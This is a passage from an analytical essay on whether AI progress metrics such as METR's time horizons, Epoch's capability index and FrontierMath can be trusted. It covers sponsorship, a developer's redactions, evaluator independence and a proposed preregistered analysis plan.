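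In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems, so this result does not show that OpenAI had cheated. But for four months, the only published score for o3 came from the company that had built the model, paid for the test and seen most of the answers.

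Epoch has since committed to disclosing any research sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data. FrontierMath is one of about 40 benchmarks in the ECI, so an inflated score on it would have a limited effect on the index's trend.

### What Anthropic could withhold

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much a developer can control without paying anyone. METR took no money from the company but used free tokens, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks.

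Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

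Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR worked from records and interviews. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not run them to check their benchmark scores.

Anthropic had even more power over a smaller METR review that October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions after making minor changes. Even a rarely used veto can bias what the public learns, because readers see only the reviews the company allows.

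Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's standard that evaluators should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR depends on Anthropic for access but also gets access from other companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study that used internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Still, METR needs the companies' permission each time.

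In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that no accountant would consider METR independent. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. He thinks the rules for auditors would probably force METR to recuse itself. He also points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

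Gyges is probably right that METR cannot restrain Anthropic, but to report a trend METR needs only the data and the freedom to publish unwelcome conclusions. It has used that freedom. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, among other things.

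METR disagreed with Anthropic again over the next report, in August. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI in the public version but put it below twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

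This is an example of what the sceptic fears. Anthropic both designed the indicator and reported the result. Its wording was literally true of its central estimate, but was also more convenient for a company with a threshold at two. Readers of the public report could not have noticed, because only METR had seen the private figures.

### Which answer they would welcome

Some of METR's incentives favour reporting faster progress, though not all do. A fast trend attracts more attention, and reporters tend to drop the qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed up METR's assessment as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting METR's range of 1.3 to 3 and its restriction to well-specified tasks. METR also exists partly to provide early warnings, which are more urgent if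 AI is improving quickly, and many of its donors presumably support it for that purpose.

Rapid progress helps developers attract investors and customers, but it can also trigger obligations under their own safety policies and strengthen the case for regulation. A company may therefore want its progress to look fast in a product launch and slower in a risk report.

Expectations are easier to test than motives, because some METR staff publish forecasts. If expectations drove METR's results, the results should be close to those forecasts. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Ajeya Cotra raised her time horizon forecast for the end of 2026 from 24 hours to over 100. In November, her colleagues reported that the longest horizon of any public model was 27 hours. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its tasks by then and Cotra had doubted that anyone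 could measure horizons this long.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, gave a central estimate of around a twofold speed-up, which was higher than a colleague had forecast. Ryan Greenblatt, who also works at METR, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, who was surprised that METR's team had not expected more. Two cases can't rule out bias, but it is reassuring that METR published one result well below a colleague's forecast and another well above.

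### What outsiders can and cannot check

Outsiders can check much of the statistical work. METR has published its analysis code and the results of its runs, and several people have used them to refit the whole trend. Anyone who suspects METR chose a convenient curve or starting date can try another. Epoch AI publishes its scores, and when it launched the ECI it planned to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks.

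About 85% of the tasks in TH1.1 are private, so outsiders can't tell whether those tasks are unfair or their estimated lengths implausible. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed or changed 68 of the original 170 tasks, mostly because of faults. Outsiders with only the published results could not have found most of those faults. They can check even less of Anthropic's index, which relies mainly on internal benchmarks.

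Publishing code also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its mistakes. The penalty that flattened METR's success curves stayed in the code for about a year after the first paper. METR then removed it and reported that the removal shortened recent models' horizons. It also published Alex Barry's finding that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is much shorter without the public tasks. A group trying to protect a dramatic headline would have had good reason to withhold both. The January revision made progress look faster, so METR has published changes in both directions. Readers can't see whether it looked equally hard for both kinds of error.

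In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can check their judgment, and a company gains less from hiring a friendly evaluator. METR's time horizon work comes fairly close to this standard. The November assessment falls well short, mainly because of Anthropic's redactions.

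### Whether a shared narrative protected weak work

Witkin offers a social version of the fourth premise. He thinks experts could have seen the flaws in METR's work but accepted it anyway because it gave "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative."

Witkin's best example is METR's choice of headline result. The original paper includes a graph for the messier half of its tasks, on which no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that this should have been the main result, since those tasks are closer to real work, and that it would have attracted far less attention. He is probably right about the attention. But the graph mostly concerns the level of ability rather than its trend, and success rates on the messier tasks rose about as fast as on the others.

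Witkin also checked whether models might have seen the answers. He matched 35 of METR's 46 HCAST task families to an earlier METR paper that rates how likely each is to appear in training data. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. Barry later found that leaving out public tasks barely changes most horizons. His test doesn't cover private tasks with public solutions, so it answers only part of the objection.

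Much of Witkin's evidence comes from METR's own papers, including the time people spent reading instructions and the comparison with METR's engineers, so METR had disclosed many of the problems. But he has a point that disclosure in an appendix does little for people who only see the graph. Most of the detailed reanalyses did not appear until 2026, after the chart had become famous.

One reader called it unhelpful to ask whether the graph "can be saved" and suggested asking how much it should change anyone's mind. The same reader recalled that some sceptics had expected the exponential trend not to hold outside software, and thought METR's later study of other domains had probably proved them wrong. Another agreed with much of the criticism but thought the straight line on a logarithmic chart mattered more than the exact hours. That is a fair defence of the claim that AI is improving exponentially,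 but it doesn't answer much of the criticism of the doubling time, the number people usually quote.

### Evidence from other fields

Researchers have measured how much analysts' choices affect results by giving many teams the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates ranged from odds 11% lower for darker-skinned players to odds 2.9 times as high, with a median of 1.3 times as high. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency to give darker-skinned players more red cards. The 29 analyses used 21 combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs nor their expertise explained much of the spread in estimates.

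Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams use the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In this case, the researchers' beliefs did seem to matter. In *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2024), Borjas and Breznau compared the results with the views on immigration that the researchers had stated beforehand. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on public support than teams that opposed it.

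Together, these studies suggest that motivated choice is a real problem, but that analysts would disagree a good deal even without it. A single team's confidence interval leaves out this disagreement.

The lesson applies more to estimates of acceleration than to the claim that time horizons are growing. In both studies the effects were small or disputed, so a change of method could reverse a conclusion. Nobody has found a reasonable analysis in which time horizons stopped growing. Estimates of acceleration are much more like the red-card example, and the range of 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic is about as wide as one would expect from that research.

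The outside reanalyses of METR's data agree more closely than the teams in these studies did. Gulyas's alternative curve and ErnestScribbler's treatment of human times each moved the 50% doubling time by less than 10%. But all the reanalyses started from METR's tasks and timings. METR had more freedom than any of the teams because it also created the data it analysed.

Medicine has the best evidence on sponsorship. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed comparisons between company-funded and other studies of drugs and medical devices. The company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. A sponsor can influence the outcome in ways these checks miss, for example by comparing its drug with a weak treatment.

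These drug and device studies apply most directly to developers that test their own models or pay for the benchmark, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. They apply less to Epoch's industry-wide trend, which doesn't evaluate a single company's product, and still less to METR, which takes no money from developers. Donors who worry about AI risk may also influence research, but we can't tell from these studies how much.

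### Which claims need an outsider

METR and Epoch AI can credibly report, without outside help, how models scored on their tests and that newer models do much better than older ones. They can also credibly report that time horizons have grown roughly exponentially over several years, because the growth is far larger than any plausible bias, the code and results are public, and people with no connection to METR have repeated the analysis. Results that go against a group's own expectations or interests deserve more trust than results that support them.

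An exact doubling time needs more support, especially when a group uses it to show that progress has recently sped up, because the choice of start date or tasks can then affect the result as much as the models do. Refitting METR's data can settle disputes about the curve, but to test the tasks and human completion times, someone else would have to write new tasks and time people recruited in a different way. AISI's cyber work partly does this with its own tasks and experts, although AISI also helps to fund METR. Claims about real work need records from employers, preferably ones that don't sell AI.

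The hardest case is whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the outsider who saw the evidence cannot share it. Publishing everything could help competitors, but a second evaluator could examine the same material under the same confidentiality terms, choose its own benchmarks and dates, and publish its own ratio. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Mowshowitz instead favours having Congress subpoena the full report.

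## Analysis plans fixed in advance and held-out tasks

A group that designs a metric can give up some of its freedom before it sees the results. Medical researchers do this by publishing their plans, and machine-learning researchers do it by keeping test data apart from training data. Four safeguards of this kind would suit a doubling time, and each deals with a different problem:

- A preregistered analysis plan is a public, dated document that sets out how analysts will collect and analyse their data, written before they see any of it. It stops them from picking a start date or a curve because they like the answer.
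- Tasks held out from developers are ones that the companies building the models can't train on. They prevent a model from scoring well because it has memorised the solutions.
- Tasks held out from analysts are ones whose results the analysts don't look at while they settle on a method. They show whether the method works on new data or merely suits the data it was tuned on.
- Reporting every reasonable specification means publishing the result of each defensible combination of choices. It exposes choices that readers would otherwise never hear about.

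None of these safeguards replaces another, because the owner of a private test suite can still try ten start dates, and a preregistered plan doesn't help if a model was already trained on the answers.

Alex Barry's March note for METR comes close to reporting every reasonable specification. These are four of its estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, all using METR's usual success curve:

| Tasks | Task lengths as recorded | Corrected for noisy task lengths |
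|---|---|---|
| All | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min |
| Private only | 7 h 11 min | 5 h 20 min |

Two yes-or-no choices change the horizon by a factor of 2.2, or about five months of progress at 131 days per doubling. But someone has to decide which specifications are reasonable, and an analyst could pad the list with ones that make little difference. Barry found that dropping either the SWAA tasks or the weighting by task family changed horizons by less than 10%. Adding twenty variations like those would make the 12-hour figure look solid.

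### What preregistration changed in medicine

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large US government-funded trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public register of clinical trials, opened in 2000. Researchers who register a trial state its main outcome before they have results. If they could choose the outcome afterward, false positives would be much more common. By the usual standard of statistical significance, a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to affect any one outcome, but a 23% chance of appearing to affect at least one of five unrelated outcomes.

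However, the comparison is observational, and other things also changed around 2000. For example, better standard treatment may have left less room for new drugs to help. Registration probably explains only part of the drop.

Registering an analysis plan also works only if researchers do it. *Registration of published randomized trials* combined 19 studies covering 5,144 trials and estimated that the share of trials registered rose from 25% in 2005 to only 52% in 2015, even though leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005. METR and Epoch AI publish most of their trend estimates on their own websites, where no journal editor can require a plan.

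Unlike a drug trial, an estimate of doubling time also has no positive or negative result. If METR has not been favouring particular answers, fixing its analysis plan in advance would not make its doubling times longer or shorter on average. It would mainly give readers a reason to believe that METR had not picked the most striking of several figures to publish.

### What evaluators already hold back

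METR keeps about 85% of the tasks in TH1.1 private, and most models score about the same when the public tasks are excluded. Keeping tasks private takes some effort, because an evaluator has to send each task to whoever runs the model. When METR tests an open-weight model, it looks for a provider that doesn't retain the data it receives.

METR also splits its tasks into a small development set, which staff use to set up each model, and a larger test set, which they use to calculate the published horizon. If staff instead chose the scaffold by its score on the test set, part of the chosen scaffold's score would be due to luck.

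This split covers how METR sets up a model, but not the statistics. METR chose its curve, weighting and start dates when it already had earlier models' test results. It also sometimes repairs tasks after a run has started, and its reviewers decide which suspicious runs to re-score. METR could reduce the risk of bias in these decisions by hiding the model's name from the reviewers.

METR could hide a random half of the task suite from its analysts, have them settle the method on the other half, and then publish the trend from the hidden half. Halving the number of tasks would widen the interval around the 131-day doubling time from 107–161 days to roughly 100–185. Barry, and later Nguyen and Fithian, used an easier method, testing each curve on task families left out of the fit. This is a weaker safeguard because they knew the full results when they decided which curves to try.

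FrontierMath has an explicit holdout. OpenAI owns 300 of its questions and has the statements and solutions for all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI mentions in its statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI employees had nonetheless publicly called the benchmark "strongly held out."

Epoch AI can compare a model's score on the 250 questions OpenAI has seen with its score on the 50 unseen questions. But because the holdout is so small, a model that scores 25% on the seen questions could have a holdout score that differs by up to 13 percentage points by chance. The comparison therefore would not clearly reveal a ten-point gain from training on the seen questions.

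Private questions can also contain mistakes that outsiders cannot find. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update addressing errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Only 12 of the current 338 problems are public. Changes to the set also make scores hard to compare. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290.

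### Public plans and a public forecast

Nobody seems to have preregistered an estimate of how fast AI is improving. No public analysis plan that predates the scores is known for METR's doubling time or the ECI's slope, though one may exist.

The closest example is *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities. Its researchers filed a plan on the Open Science Framework, a public site for dated research plans. The plan covers a year-on-year slope and a gap measured in ECI points, and the paper lists its departures from the plan. For most results, but not the slope, the researchers also committed in advance to how the abstract would describe each possible outcome. However, they say only that the plan was timestamped before the preprint, which does not show that they wrote it before seeing the data.

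A plan also has to be public for anyone to check its date. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) had a private plan, recorded about six minutes before the first draft of the results. The paper acknowledges that the computation may have come before the plan, and it presents the analysis as not preregistered.

Public forecasts can serve some of the same purposes as an analysis plan fixed in advance. In February 2026, soon after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, a forecaster tried to predict METR's result for the model before METR published it. The forecaster added four benchmarks to the data behind the ECI, recalculated each model's capability from ten hard benchmarks, and worked out how capability related to METR's horizons for eight models from 2025.

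This put Opus 4.6 far above the 7.9 hours that the forecaster's Twitter followers had guessed on average, largely because of its high score on ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic had published only its more flattering scores, and used judgement to settle on 8.7 hours. METR's estimate, after its March correction, was 12 hours.

Both the forecast and METR's estimates changed within two weeks. On 20 February, the day METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6, the forecaster added a revision. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had also done very well on ARC-AGI-2, so refitting the index lowered that benchmark's estimated difficulty and put OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, reversing their order. On 3 March, METR removed the penalty that had been inflating its horizon estimates for the strongest models.

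The forecast of 8.7 hours was 28% below METR's estimate of 12 hours, but 63% above the 5 hours 20 minutes that Barry got from private tasks with the noise correction. Nobody had said beforehand which figure the forecast would be judged against. It missed METR's estimate by half a doubling, which is small given that estimate's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Because the forecaster wrote everything down, anyone can see which part of the forecast came from the index and which from judgement.

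A dated record also shows when people overreact. In January, Cotra gave a 60% chance that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be between 15 and 40 hours. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she forecast over 100 hours. November's result of 27 hours fits her January forecast much better, as far as the old and new suites can be compared.

### When the plan itself goes out of date

An analysis plan for measuring AI progress has to fix the rule for changing tasks, because a fixed list of tasks can become outdated within months. METR released TH1.1 in January 2026 and by May was warning that TH1.1 could not reliably measure the best models. A drug trial, by contrast, can keep the same main outcome for years.

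A plan can also preserve a mistake. If METR had preregistered its code in March 2025, the plan would have included the penalty on steep curves and committed METR to reporting horizons up to 25% too long for its strongest models. Departing from the plan to correct such an error would clearly be justified.

METR could have caught this mistake by testing its code on simulated data. In such a test, an analyst invents agents with known horizons, simulates their successes and failures on tasks of the same lengths as the real ones, and checks whether the code recovers those horizons. Including agents with horizons near the length of the longest tasks would probably have shown the problem. The test takes a few hours, and the analyst sees no results from real models that could tempt them to adjust the method.

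### A plan for the next doubling time

A workable plan for METR could have these rules:

1. Tasks: METR publishes quotas for each kind of work and each doubling of task length. On a set date, it fills them at random from all the tasks that have passed its quality checks. The staff who do the checks don't see how models performed.
2. Overlap: before METR switches to a new suite or new testing software, at least six models that span two years or more run on both the old and the new. METR publishes the trend on the old tasks, the new tasks and the tasks they share.
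3. Human times: at least a third of the tasks of eight hours or more, chosen at random, get three successful baselines each. Failed attempts count as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent on it.
4. Models: METR names in advance the developers whose main releases it will test. Every tested model that sets a record goes on the line, and METR remeasures all of them on a new suite unless they have been withdrawn.
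5. Window: the headline doubling time covers only models released after the plan.
6. Curve: METR fits success curves with one slope for all models and a straight trend line on a logarithmic scale. It reports its original curve and a more flexible one alongside.
7. Saturation: METR stops adding models to the line once the upper end of a model's interval is longer than the longest task.
8. Deviations: METR can correct an error at any time, but it publishes the date, the reason, whether staff had already seen the results, and the doubling time with and without the change.

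Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon relative to the distribution from which the tasks are drawn. Without the first rule, which governs how tasks are selected, nobody can say what that distribution is or whether a new suite comes from the same one.

The rule on human times would be the most expensive. Suppose a suite has 30 long tasks that take people 15 hours on average, and half of all attempts fail. Timing ten of them would take about 60 attempts and 900 hours, and would cost $45,000 to $90,000 before bonuses. METR would then know the average error of its estimates to within a factor of about two, based on Barry's figures for the noise in human times. That precision is just enough to detect the 2.2-fold overestimate that would explain away the 2025 acceleration, but not enough to detect an overestimate of a third.

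The time window is the hardest choice to make fairly, because anyone who writes a plan today already knows how fast horizons have grown since 2019, 2023 and 2024. Only future models are unseen, so a fair test has to wait for them. Suppose eight models a year set records, and their horizons scatter around the trend by about 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.3. If the true doubling time is 3.6 months, the 95% interval after one year would run from about 2.7 to 5.3 months. That would rule out METR's original estimate of seven months but not January's 4.3. After two years, the interval would be about 3.3 to 4.0 months, which would rule out both. By then, horizons would have grown a hundredfold, so METR would almost certainly need a new suite partway through and would depend on the overlap rule.

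The curve that uses one slope for all models has predicted held-out tasks most accurately. It is also simple. In January, METR acknowledged that a flexible curve would be better than its own, but said it wanted methods that people could easily understand.

An analysis plan would also need rules for work that people grade. Newsroom America reports that, in METR's terms, models' designs for new AI evaluations have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. To measure a trend this way, METR would have to define the bar in writing and have its staff grade a mix of old and new designs without knowing which model produced each one.

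Here is how the plan would have treated the main changes of 2026:

| Change | Under the plan |
|---|---|
| January: METR removes or repairs 68 faulty tasks | Allowed, with reasons and the trend both ways |
| January: METR adds 73 tasks that had become ready | Allowed only where the quotas had room |
| January: long tasks with baselines go from 6 of 14 to 5 of 31 | Caught, since 16% is below the minimum of a third |
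| January: METR does not remeasure Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Forbidden, unless they had been withdrawn |
| January: METR changes its testing software | Allowed, but with six models run on both systems instead of five |
| February: METR adds Opus 4.6 | Forbidden on the trend line, since its interval reaches 66 hours and the longest task takes 30 |
| March: METR removes the penalty on steep curves | Allowed as a correction, with the doubling time both ways |
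| November: METR introduces TH2 | Allowed as a new series, but forbidden to join it to the old one without the overlap runs |

The plan would have allowed most of these changes, but mainly it would have required METR to publish more numbers. In January, for example, 102 tasks were the same in both suites. A doubling time calculated from those tasks alone would have shown how much of the drop from 165 days to 131 came from the repairs and additions. The saturation rule would also have applied in February, eleven weeks before METR posted its warning.

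Developers can withdraw models before anyone runs the comparison. METR could test an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks only by using its old software shortly before OpenAI withdrew the models. Open-weight models would be safer reference points because developers can't withdraw them.

### The case for openness instead

METR could rely on outsiders to check its work instead of fixing its analysis plans in advance and holding out tasks. It already publishes its code, its data and a dated log of changes, and outside reanalysis now takes very little effort. ErnestScribbler reports that AI wrote nearly all the code for the November check of human times. Commenters on *How to game the METR plot* used language models to analyse METR's data, and one pointed out that many different success curves lead to the same exponential trend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes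 a competing hypothesis to the exponential trend itself.

Openness also leads to findings that nobody would have thought to put in a plan. Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes by exploring the data with a more flexible curve. METR's own checks have also improved without a plan. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes a section on robustness and an appendix on diagnostics.

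A preregistered plan would add little to estimates of the long-run trend, because outsiders have refitted METR's data in many ways and keep finding rapid exponential growth.

Outside checks are a weaker safeguard for recent changes in the rate because they take time. ErnestScribbler's came 20 months after METR's first chart. They also start from the tasks and human times that METR chose, and reanalysts, like METR, pick their methods after seeing the data. An outsider can show that another start date gives another answer, but not which start date METR would have picked before it knew the results. Writing an analysis plan in advance would take a few days, and METR could adopt some of its rules, such as those on the window and on deviations from the plan, without paying for more baselines.

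Openness helps least with METR's work on Anthropic, because outsiders can't reanalyse evidence that the company has redacted. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an analyst's expectations can influence the conclusions. But a plan written before METR gets access would contain nothing for Anthropic to redact. METR could publish its rules for choosing benchmarks and models, the date that separates the earlier period from the recent one, and the formula for the acceleration, and later report the single ratio they produce. Because the choice of analysis can decide whether that ratio passes the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, a plan would help readers more here than for any of METR's public trends.
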